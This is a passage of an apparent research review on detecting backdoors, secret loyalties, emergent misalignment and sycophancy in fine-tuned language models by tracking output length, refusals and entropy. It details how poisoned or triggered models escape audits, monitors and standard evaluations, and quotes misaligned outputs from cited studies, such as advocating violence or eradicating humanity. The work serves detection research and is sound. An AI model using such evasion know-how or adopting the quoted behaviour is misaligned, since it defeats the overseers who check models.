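Each technique produced 30 completions per model and level, for 150 in total. Without the politician's name, auditors found nothing in any of the seven models, even when they knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. A true detection rate of about 2% could still produce zero detections in 150 completions.

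Detection rates rose slightly when the auditor knew the politician's identity, to 4.7% for the 1.5B model, 3.3% for the 7B model and 6.0% for the 32B model. Direct questioning of the 7B model worked best, succeeding in five of 30 attempts. For the models trained on diluted data, the rate never exceeded one in 150. These figures are hand-checked. Across the whole study, only 71 of the 106 completions that the automated judge flagged revealed the loyalty. Models often invent hidden objectives when pressed for one, so an auditor who did not already know the answer would have had many false leads.

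Automated auditing did not do much better. Petri, a tool in which one model probes another's behaviour through conversation, gave the trained and untrained models roughly the same scores until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. With that knowledge, Lamerton and Roger found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But they also found it in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5B model, which already encouraged extreme acts for this politician. Comparing politicians was more informative. Static audits of the trained 7B model with full details had a detection rate of 18% for the real politician and between 4% and 8% for four others.

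The detection rate was low partly because the loyalty activated much less reliably in conversations unlike its training data. In the models trained on diluted data, Petri elicited it in only three of 60 conversations, even with full knowledge of the loyalty. A behaviour that rarely appears is hard to find but also does less harm. Lamerton and Roger think a better-resourced attacker could make the loyalty more reliable. A developer watching canary statistics still has less chance of finding it than these auditors, who asked about hidden objectives.

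Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random transcripts from each training set from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning). They gave it no information about the politician or the condition.

| Poisoned share of the data | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
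| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These figures measure how many alarms were correct but not how many poisoned transcripts the monitor missed. A random sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned transcripts respectively, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40% of the poisoned transcripts and about 2% of the ordinary ones. That detection rate is more than enough when several per cent of the data is poisoned, because one correct alarm can start an investigation.

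The monitor would be much less useful against a small number of poisoned documents, such as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' result. If those were hidden among a million others, a sample of 100 would have only a 2.5% chance of including one. If the monitor read all million and its accuracy stayed the same, it would flag about 100 poisoned documents and more than 20,000 harmless ones. This estimate is rough because it rests on nine correct alarms, and the poison in that test was easy to recognise because it openly encouraged violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that training data can look innocuous and still pass on a hidden trait.

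### Side effects on ordinary prompts

A second experiment, *BADENGRAM*, did include a small check on harmless questions. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, so that a meaningless string in the prompt would make the model answer harmful requests. The backdoor changes only 0.019% of the parameters, in the part of the model that looks up stored values based on the words in the input.

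The researchers trained one version of the backdoor on each of two sets of harmful requests and tested each version on requests held back from its set. On 115 requests from HarmBench, the backdoored model gave harmful answers to 0.9% without the trigger and 47.8% with it. The clean model gave harmful answers to 1.7% without the trigger, a difference of one request. On 50 requests from AdvBench, neither model gave any harmful answers without the trigger, but the backdoored model gave them to 64.0% with it. For these tests, the study reports harmful answers, not refusals, so the refusal rate without the trigger could still have changed if the model had replaced refusals with harmless evasions. It could not have fallen much through new harmful answers.

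The check on harmless prompts used 100 factual questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Without the trigger, the clean model answered 87% correctly and the backdoored model 84%. The standard error of that difference is about five percentage points, so the three-point gap is well within sampling error. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the test could reliably detect only a drop of about 14 points or more. It therefore rules out serious damage but could miss a modest loss.

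Two details weaken the check as evidence about canary statistics. Fogel and colleagues used other SQuAD prompts during training to teach the altered component to stay inactive, so the test resembled material that the training had protected. They also generated 96 tokens for every answer and checked only whether the right answer appeared among them, so the scores don't show how long the answers would naturally have been. They did not report token entropy.

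When the same check included the trigger, the backdoored model answered 89% of the harmless questions correctly and the clean model 90%. This backdoor therefore had a noticeable effect only when the trigger appeared with a harmful request. A developer who happened to include the string in a set of ordinary factual questions would have seen nothing unusual.

Some backdoors also degrade a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. In a much smaller model, Fogel and colleagues compared a narrow change to the stored values with one that could alter about 39,000 rows of the memory tables. The broad change was no more effective, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 89.3%, compared with 99.6% for the narrow change. Every ordinary input they examined used some of the rows that the broad change could alter, whereas only 42% used any that the narrow change could alter. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a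 Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on harmful triggers degraded a model's behaviour beyond the intended output, a problem closely tied to emergent misalignment.

Side effects can also be temporary. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a 7B model with a conventional backdoor, using a fixed phrase as the trigger and a short declaration of love for the politician as the payload. Within 900 training examples, the model learned to respond to the trigger every time. After about 1,000 examples, it also produced the payload on 21% of inputs without the trigger. By 16,000 examples, that rate had dropped to 1%.

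Output length should have caught the early misfires. Suppose ordinary answers average 400 tokens and a misfire replaces the whole answer with five. Misfires on 21% of prompts would shorten the mean answer by about 83 tokens, which no developer could overlook. At 1%, the mean would drop by only four tokens, barely more than the standard error of 3.5 tokens for 10,000 answers per checkpoint in the earlier example. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would probably miss a backdoor that had been obvious for a short time in between. (Lamerton and Roger counted misfires but did not measure length.)

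A few backdoors are designed to be obvious on ordinary prompts. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) include a password lock among the six kinds they study in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. A locked model tells users their password is wrong and declines to help until they supply the right one, so its refusal rate on ordinary prompts would jump.

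### Confidence when the trigger is present

There is a stronger case for monitoring entropy when the prompt contains a trigger, because a backdoor with a fixed payload trains the model to produce the same text every time. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a dataset of 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. In three passes through the data, the model is trained on the payload 3,000 times but on each ordinary example only three times. It memorises the payload so thoroughly that, once it starts producing it, every next token is almost certain. Wang and colleagues call this a sequence lock.

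Ordinary text also contains many near-certain tokens, but eventually several continuations become plausible. ConfGuard therefore flags the answer and stops generation when the model gives more than ten consecutive tokens a probability above 0.99. A probability of 0.99 also implies low entropy, at most 0.17 nats with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, however the model divides the remaining 1%.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models, three data sets and five kinds of trigger, including rare words, a particular sentence structure and the style of the Bible. The payload in their main tests was a command to download and run a script. Averaged over the five triggers, ConfGuard caught between 94% and 99.8% of the triggered answers and wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 18.6% of the ordinary ones, depending on the model and data set. In the worst case, with a web link as the payload, it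 flagged 60% of ordinary answers. False-alarm rates were highest for Qwen on a set of common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included those questions or similar ones, which made its confidence on them unusually high.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked positions across a whole text instead of writing from left to right. It gives evidence that in these models, too, a trigger concentrates the output around the attacker's chosen behaviour, and that this concentration is weaker without the trigger.

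Mean token entropy would hide most of this signal. If a 300-token answer averages 0.5 nats per token and a payload makes 20 of its tokens almost certain, the answer's average falls by only about 0.03 nats. Averaging over prompts without the trigger dilutes the signal further, as it does for length and refusals. ConfGuard avoids both problems because it checks for an unbroken run of almost certain tokens within each answer and evaluates every answer separately.

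This detection method still needs an answer that contains the payload, so it suits monitoring live traffic better than comparing checkpoints. A developer who compares checkpoints chooses the prompts in advance without knowing the trigger, so the payload will probably never appear. A live monitor runs on whatever users send, so when somebody uses the trigger, it can stop the resulting answer partway through.

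Testing possible triggers one by one is rarely practical. *BackFlush* (2026) points out that detection methods that measure entropy across the vocabulary have to go through all of it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that means 128,000 tests for one-token triggers and about 16 billion for two-token triggers. The trigger in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* is longer still, a Latin phrase of nine tokens.

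False alarms are a problem for live monitoring, however. Wang and colleagues used test sets in which half the prompts contained a trigger, whereas real traffic might contain very few. If a service gave a million answers a day and one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be 100 triggered answers a day. At the rates it achieved for Llama on general chat, ConfGuard would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 52,700 other answers, so only about one alarm in 530 would be real. Grouping the flagged answers by the text of the locked run should make a fixed payload easier to find, because it repeats word for word, although harmless stock phrases repeat too.

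ConfGuard's detection also depends on how long the payload is and how often the model saw it in training. A payload of ten tokens or fewer cannot exceed the threshold on its own, so ConfGuard would probably miss the short declaration of love in Lamerton and Roger's comparison model. On the common-sense questions, detection improved only gradually as the poisoned share of the training data grew, approaching 100% when that share reached about 15%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that sees too few poisoned examples does not form a strong sequence lock. They also counted an answer as triggered only if it contained the complete payload, so their detection rates exclude answers with partial or altered payloads.

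Payloads with no fixed text are the most serious gap. All three payloads that Wang and colleagues tested were fixed strings, and their explanation for the sequence lock depends on repetition. The secret loyalty has no fixed string, because the model adapts its encouragement to each conversation. The Latin phrase makes a model answer in French, but the French text depends on the question. Several of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues study, such as harmful advice for users in a particular country, also produce different text each time. Training these backdoors doesn't make any one long sequence almost certain, so there is no clear reason for a rule that looks for such a sequence to work.

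*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which is mainly about recovering triggers from a model's weights, describes models that answer simple factual questions, such as the capital of Peru. Users sometimes suggest an answer. Without the trigger, the models answer correctly about 88% of the time, whatever the user suggests. With it, they almost always agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. As with the swapped "yes" and "no", if the model is as confident of "Quito" as it was of "Lima", output length, refusal rate and token entropy could all stay the same, even on a test set made up entirely of triggered prompts.

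A live monitor can instead examine the model's internal activity as it processes each prompt, which does not require a repeated output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several such detectors. It scores each by the probability that it rates a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a simple trigger modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, every detector scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. When the trigger depended on a more complex context, two of the established detectors scored close to chance, while the paper's own method remained nearly perfect. Training that deliberately disguised the backdoor's internal traces also weakened the established detectors, although the backdoor still worked every time.

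## Experiments with emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment should be easier to notice than a backdoor because it appears without a trigger. The model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, so a developer who reads enough of its answers will see that something is wrong. Counting only tokens and refusals may not reveal the problem, because a harmful answer can be as long as the harmless one it replaces, and neither is a refusal.

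### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reproduces some of the training data. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file. The answer's code copies the file and then gives every user of the computer full access to the copy, without a comment explaining this.

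The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

Two comparisons helped Betley and colleagues identify the cause. Models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or when trained on the same insecure answers to requests that gave a legitimate reason for the flaws, such as testing a security scanner. The second comparison is especially useful here because the training answers are identical with and without that reason. If someone measured all three canary statistics on the two resulting models, any difference would come from what the models had learned about the purpose of the code.

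The rate of harmful answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the headline result came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. About 20% of answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6% for 48 questions fixed in advance.

Even the lower rate is high enough for a reader to notice. If each answer independently has a 6% chance of being harmful, a developer who reads 50 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. However, the questions were open-ended and invited the model to express wishes and opinions, for example by naming something it wants. A developer who reads only answers to programming questions might see nothing worse than bad code.

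The model also has no reason to refuse a question about its wishes. The original model names a harmless wish and the misaligned one names a harmful wish, so the refusal rate on such questions can stay at zero throughout. This is the main difference between emergent misalignment and an older problem that Domingues and colleagues describe, in which fine-tuning makes a model comply with harmful requests it used to decline, which lowers the refusal rate by definition. Emergent misalignment lowers it only if the model also starts to comply with such requests.

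### A benchmark with harmless controls

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure emergent misalignment consistently across models. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on each of thirteen data sets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. The data sets included the insecure code, flawed mathematics, sycophantic answers, openly malicious answers, and incorrect advice on subjects such as finance, law and car repair.

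The researchers also trained a control for every fine-tuned model. Twelve of the thirteen data sets had a matched benign control. The exception was insecure code, whose control used secure code but shared fewer than 5% of the prompts.

The test consists of 3,202 prompts, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content; hostility to humans; help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; other dangerous content; deception; discrimination; false factual claims; and sycophancy. For each model, the researchers removed prompts on the subject of its training data. A model trained on insecure code got no requests for malware, because a harmful answer would only show that it had learned its training task. Two judge models scored each response for the behaviour being tested and, separately, for coherence, meaning whether the model had understood the prompt and replied meaningfully. The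 misalignment rates count only coherent responses.

Some behaviours were common before any fine-tuning, which left them less room to grow. Domingues and colleagues therefore express each change as a share of the room that remained. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every response shows the behaviour. The scaling matters most for deception, which EMERGE tests with prompts that press the model to deny something it knows. Gemma-4-31B already made such denials in 70% of responses, so a rise of 12 percentage points gave a shift of 0.425.

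The table gives each model's average over the thirteen data sets. The last three columns are plain changes in percentage points.

| Model | Misalignment shift | Refusal rate | Coherent responses | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
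| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +3.8 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −1.6 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The controls show that the content of the training answers caused the misalignment. The average shift was 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers and −0.023 for the controls, so harmless training left the models very slightly better behaved. However, Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. For that model, some of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from training on any kind of code.

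Qwen3.8-27B barely changed in any respect, and Domingues and colleagues suspect the training method is the reason. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In this model, the added weights did not reach one of the main pathways in 48 of the 64 layers, so the result may reflect weak training more than a robust model.

### Refusals

The refusal rate changed much less than misalignment did. It fell in four models, rose in three and stayed the same in one, and the largest change was 6.3 points. It was somewhat informative, since the three most susceptible models also had the three largest falls, but the next two most susceptible models refused more often after fine-tuning. In Gemma-3-12B, abusive answers rose by 17 points and expressions of hostility to humans by 24 points. Refusals also rose, by 2.5 points, so a developer who saw only the refusal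 rate would have concluded that the model had become slightly more cautious.

Misalignment can grow without a matching drop in refusals, as it did in Ministral-3-14B. After fine-tuning, the model's rate of harmful answers was 58 points higher on dangerous requests, 63 points higher on prompts that invite abuse, and 16 points higher on questions about weapons. If all the additional harmful answers had replaced refusals, the overall refusal rate would have fallen by about 17 points, assuming it weights the eight behaviours equally. It fell by 6.3 points. This comparison is rough because the rates of harmful answers exclude incoherent responses. Still, unless refusals rose on other prompts, many of the new harmful answers probably replaced something other than a refusal.

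The prompts suggest that many of the harmful answers replaced disagreement rather than refusals. All 402 prompts about hostility to humans, and 158 of the 400 about abuse, ask for the model's view of a statement. One group of statements favours AI systems that operate without human oversight. A healthy model disagrees with such statements and a misaligned one agrees, so neither has to refuse. Ministral almost never expressed hostility to humans before fine-tuning, but afterwards it did so in 46% of its responses, averaged over the thirteen data sets.

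Averaging over data sets may also hide larger changes. Domingues and colleagues report one refusal figure per model, without a breakdown by data set. If refusal fell by 30 points after training on one data set and did not change after training on the other twelve, the table would show a fall of 2.3 points. They do break down capability by data set. The models lost only 1.4 points of capability on average, but those trained on incorrect legal advice lost 10.6 points on a multiple-choice test of school science.

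EMERGE also gives no refusal rates for the controls, so it doesn't show whether harmless fine-tuning changes the refusal rate just as much. Other evidence suggests that it can. Kaplan's harmless medical training lowered refusals of harmful requests by 8.5 points, and two of the models that Fraser and colleagues trained on the same data differed by nine points. Every change in the refusal column is smaller than either of these. An alarm set loosely enough not to go off during ordinary fine-tuning would have missed the average change in all eight models.

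That conclusion applies to a mixed set of prompts, about half of which test for behaviors such as sycophancy and false claims, where refusals matter little. Refusal rate should be a more sensitive measure on a set of only openly harmful requests. In Kaplan's experiment, training on subtly harmful medical advice lowered refusals of such requests by 16 points more than training on correct advice did. Similarly, in EMERGE, harmful answers to dangerous requests rose by an average of 16 points across the eight models and fell slightly in the controls.

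Even so, such a set would catch only the more susceptible models. The rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose 58 points for Ministral and 26 for Llama, but about eight for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B and three for Gemma-4-31B. If every additional harmful answer had replaced a refusal, an alarm that tolerated an 8.5-point drop in refusal rate would have gone off for four of the eight models.

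### Coherence

The share of coherent responses fell in all eight models, by more than ten points in six of them, and changed more than the refusal rate did. None of the three canary statistics measures coherence, but they might reflect it indirectly, since a judge also marks confused or rambling responses as incoherent, and these could easily be longer than usual or have higher entropy.

It is less clear that lost coherence is a sign of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues regard it as a side effect of fine-tuning, because the models that lost more coherence were not consistently the ones that became more misaligned. Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence, but its misalignment shift was less than half of Ministral's. As with refusals, a comparison with the controls is missing. If harmless training reduces coherence as much, a developer who investigated every drop would mostly find ordinary updates.

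A smaller experiment suggests a closer link between misalignment and incoherence. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. They then looked for the attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another) most responsible for the change. When they replaced the output of five heads in the finance model with that of the original model, the share of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, and the number of coherent answers rose from 118 to 132 out of 144. The sports model improved similarly, but the medical model gained little coherence. These differences are weak evidence that the same internal changes cause both problems, because the answers came from only nine prompts.

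Lost coherence also limits what EMERGE can show about misalignment. The judges' misalignment scores count only for coherent responses, so the rates for Qwen3-8B and Ministral are based on a considerably smaller share of the answers after fine-tuning than before. Domingues and colleagues recalculated the rates using only prompts that both versions of a model had answered coherently, and the results hardly changed.

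Lost capability explains most of the misalignment poorly. Models trained on bad answers lost 1.4 points of capability on average, while the controls gained 0.1. This gap is small compared with the difference in behaviour. Ministral is a partial exception because it had the largest shift in behaviour and the largest loss of capability, so some of its false answers may simply be mistakes.

### Entropy on supplied answers

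Giordani measured token entropy in three versions of a Qwen programming model with 32 billion parameters. The base model had only general pretraining. The instruct model was also trained to follow instructions and behave safely, and the insecure model was the instruct model further trained on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. Giordani gave each model a prompt and an existing answer for 400 examples from each of nine data sets, and averaged the token entropy over each answer.

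| Supplied answers | Instruct | Insecure | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Alpaca (programming) | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.19 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| Alpaca Reward (general questions) | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| Insecure code | 0.65 | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| Toxic (harmful instructions) | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Anthropic HHRF (dialogues) | 1.35 | 1.57 | 2.13 |
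| Toxic QA (harmful requests) | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Implicit Toxic (veiled insults) | 1.30 | 1.60 | 2.11 |

The insecure model was more uncertain than the instruct model on all nine data sets, by between 6% and 30%. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that emergent misalignment might change a canary statistic. It also contradicts the idea that the model simply swaps a good answer for a bad one and stays equally confident.

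Giordani compared the two models' next-word probabilities after the text "I wish I could". The instruct model concentrated its probability on a few words, such as "help" and "provide". The insecure model spread its probability more widely, and its likely continuations included "control" and "erase".

A developer could not rely on this signal yet, because Giordani did not measure a model after harmless fine-tuning. Two results suggest that such a model's entropy might rise too. The insecure model's entropy rose at least as much on harmless programming questions and general instructions as on toxic text, and on every data set the model moved between 25% and 44% of the way back towards the base model. Further training of almost any kind might weaken the learned patterns that kept the instruct model's next-word entropy low. The model trained on the same insecure answers, but paired with legitimate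 requests, would be an ideal control.

The entropy figures were also measured on text that the models didn't write. Developers comparing checkpoints usually have each one write its own answers, and entropy tends to be lower when a model continues its own text. The row for insecure code shows that entropy measured on supplied text can be misleading. After training on that code, the model assigned it a much higher probability than the instruct model did, yet the trained model's entropy was higher. The instruct model's entropy was lower because its predictions were fairly confident, but they often favored a different token from the one in the supplied code.

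The expected change in entropy also depends on why emergent misalignment happens, which is disputed. Giordani argues that fine-tuning erodes the safety training and lets the base model's tendencies return. If so, entropy should rise towards the base model's level, as it does in the table. Domingues and colleagues cite other work that traces the effect to a misaligned persona already latent in the model, which fine-tuning strengthens. There is no obvious reason for a consistent persona to raise entropy, so on this account entropy could stay the same. The table fits the erosion account better, but it covers only one fine-tuned model and has no harmless control, so it doesn't rule out the persona account.

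### Output length

Output length is the least studied of the three statistics here. Domingues and colleagues generated millions of responses of up to 600 tokens but do not report their lengths. In Giordani's measurements, length could not vary because the answers were fixed in advance.

Individual examples can suggest that outputs became longer or shorter. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The same model trained on insecure code wrote 22 words about hunting the person down with a gun. The second completion is seven times as long, but they included it for its content, so it is weak evidence about average length.

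The format of the training answers probably affects output length more than their harmfulness does. In the examples that Giordani reproduces, the insecure answers consist entirely of code. A model trained on thousands of such answers may reply to other questions in code or in fewer words, which would change the average length, but training on secure code could have the same effect. Domingues and colleagues recount that Dickson, in *The Devil in the Details* (2025), found that the reported rate of emergent misalignment also depends heavily on the format of the response.

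A fair test would compare the lengths of answers from a misaligned model and its matched control. The researchers would also have to check that the harmful and harmless training answers were equally long, because otherwise the models might have learned the difference in length from those answers.

### How common the effect is

If emergent misalignment is rare, it matters less that a canary statistic misses it, but researchers disagree about how rare it is. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences that did not steer them towards harm, and compared each model with the same model trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, with its misalignment rising by 23 points on a test of deception, for example.

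Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model twice with different random seeds. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so with one seed but not the other. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, larger models tended to show a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.67.

EMERGE seems to contradict this. Seven of its eight models shifted, all with at most 70 billion parameters, and size made no clear difference. Haseeb and Tahir's model is even smaller, but 27% to 35% of its answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned, depending on the type of advice.

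Differences in training data account for much of the disagreement. In open models, insecure code seems to cause little misalignment and bad advice a lot. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a direct comparison by Chua and colleagues (2025), who found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. EMERGE also trained eight models on insecure code and found that their average rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions was zero.

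Researchers' choice of data probably makes emergent misalignment look more common than it would be by accident. Where a data set came in overt and subtle versions, Domingues and colleagues used the most overt one. They also required at least 4,000 training examples. A developer who accidentally lets some bad advice into a large training set would usually have a smaller share of bad answers, and less blatant ones.

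The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and identified the last one where the model was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task of writing insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after only 8 of 40 steps, having learned 93% of the task under one seed and 100% under the other. A developer tracking progress on the task would therefore have seen little change over the remaining 32 steps, while the misalignment appeared and grew.

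Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping training early avoids emergent misalignment. In five of the seven cases where a model became misaligned, stopping in time would have kept at least 90% of what it had learned about the task. But a developer can choose the right moment only by testing for misalignment at each checkpoint. A result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, because 720 completions per checkpoint may be too few to show a difference.

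### Models that pass the test

A targeted evaluation is much more sensitive than a canary statistic. In EMERGE, all eight models expressed hostility to humans in less than 1% of their responses to prompts on that subject before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the average rate was 23%, while the rate for the matched controls hardly changed. A few dozen of these prompts would have exposed most of the models that the refusal rate missed.

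But a targeted evaluation can also fail to detect a change in a model. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on flawed mathematics both had an average score of zero on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. On EMERGE's own prompts, however, the insecure-code models had a discrimination shift of 0.18, and the flawed-mathematics models had a deception shift of 0.31.

The eight questions measure the overall size of the effect fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two tests, but they are much worse at showing which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

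Attempts to fix emergent misalignment can make it harder to find. Schreiber and Goldstein describe inoculation prompting, which alters the training data to suppress an unwanted behaviour. It reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Their own method, early stopping, has a similar weakness. An early-stopped Qwen3-235B passed the ordinary test but behaved much like the fully trained model when given adversarial prompts.

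Dubiński and colleagues describe conditional misalignment in a 2026 paper of that name. According to Domingues and colleagues' summary of the paper, some common remedies for emergent misalignment hide it instead of removing it, so the model passes standard evaluations but misbehaves when the context contains a particular cue. A routine set of prompts may not contain that cue, so the developer faces the same difficulty as with a backdoor.

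## Experiments on sycophancy and on shifts of persona or values

Sycophancy is harder to notice than emergent misalignment. Most readers would see that something is wrong with an answer that advocates eradicating humanity, but praise for a bad plan looks like ordinary politeness unless the reader knows the plan is bad.

Suppose a user who has never sold a candle wants to spend all their savings on a thousand of them to sell at a market. The old checkpoint answers, "No, test a small batch first; buyers may ignore these candles and unsold stock costs you money." The new checkpoint answers, "Yes, order the full batch now; buyers will love these candles and early stock puts you ahead."

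Each answer has 17 words. If each is also 20 tokens long, output length is unchanged. Neither answer is a refusal, so the refusal rate is unchanged too. Entropy depends on how spread out each checkpoint's next-token probabilities were. If both averaged 0.4 nats per token, all three statistics are the same before and after, although the advice has reversed.

Real answers would rarely match so neatly. A sycophantic model might open with a compliment or leave out a list of risks. If a 12-token compliment appears in 20% of answers, the mean rises by 2.4 tokens, which is less than the 3.5-token standard error in the earlier example with 10,000 answers per checkpoint. If 20% of answers lose a 60-token list of risks, the mean falls by 12 tokens. That is more than sampling noise would usually produce, but less than the 20-word spread in reasoning length between training runs that differed only in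 random seed.

### Agreement without a change of length

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice experiment close to the candle example. Six models answered each question with and without a suggested wrong answer, which came either from the user or from "a Stanford professor".

In one condition, the models had to reply with a single fixed sentence that named a letter, so the length could hardly vary. On questions Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without a suggestion, it still switched to the user's wrong answer 38% of the time and to the professor's 84% of the time.

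In the other condition, the models reasoned step by step before answering. For three open models, the table shows the mean length of that reasoning and how often the model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one.

| Model | Tokens, no suggestion | Tokens, with suggestion | Switched to user's answer | Switched to professor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 223.5 | 223.2 | 8.2% | 20.7% |
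| Llama-3.1-8B | 380.3 | 372.2 | 25.1% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 140.1 | 149.5 | 14.5% | 23.3% |

Only Gemma's change in token count was statistically significant, and it was small compared with the normal variation between responses. Sentiment scores also barely changed. The reasoning did differ in substance. On factual questions, sycophantic reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then switched to the suggested one. On questions of opinion, it usually listed only the advantages of the suggested choice.

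The token counts include responses that resisted the suggestion, which dilutes any difference in the sycophantic ones. The study also compares one model under two prompts, whereas a developer compares two checkpoints on the same prompts. It shows that a suggestion can lead a model away from a correct answer without changing the response length, but training might still change length for other reasons.

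### Training models to agree

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, fine-tuned open GPT-OSS and Qwen models on examples in which a user states a view in a question and the answer agrees with it. The original data set had no reasoning to accompany the answers, so they had GPT-5-mini write it.

They then tested for side effects, using the multiple-choice test MMLU to measure general capability. They measured misalignment with TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite answers based on common false beliefs; StrongREJECT, which contains harmful requests; open-ended questions about topics such as wishes and power; and tasks designed to elicit lies. Misalignment rose by less than five percentage points on every measure.

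StrongREJECT is the closest of these to a refusal test, although it scores how harmful the responses are instead of counting refusals. The small increase suggests that learning to agree with users made the models little more likely to comply with harmful requests. Even if the whole increase had come from fewer refusals, it would have been smaller than the 8.5-point drop that Kaplan measured after harmless medical training.

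None of these tests measures length or entropy, and the training data could have affected both. The models learned from reasoning in GPT-5-mini's style, so they may have picked up its typical length as well as learning to agree. To separate the two effects, researchers would again need a matched benign control trained on equally long answers.

Baek and colleagues also found that sycophancy training made models better at distinguishing an AI researcher's writing from an ordinary user's. They first trained the models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) when a conversation looked like a test, then gave them programming questions alongside passages that imitated one of the two styles. The improvement after sycophancy training was significant in three models and weaker in a fourth. Developers compute canary statistics on prompts they have chosen or written themselves. If a more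 agreeable model also responds more strongly to who seems to be asking, those prompts may represent its behaviour with ordinary users less well. The experiment tested only whether the models picked up on the style, so it is unknown whether the length of their responses or their refusals would also depend on it.

### Confidence before and after a user objects

Entropy on neutral questions measures how confident a model is in its answers, but sycophancy also depends on how much a user's suggestion shifts those answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints from five model series. The study recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions, first without a suggestion and then with one.

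Let $\hat{a}$ be the model's own answer, $x$ the suggested answer, $p_0$ the probabilities without the suggestion and $p_s$ those with it. The model's initial lead for its own answer, and the amount of that lead the suggestion removes, are

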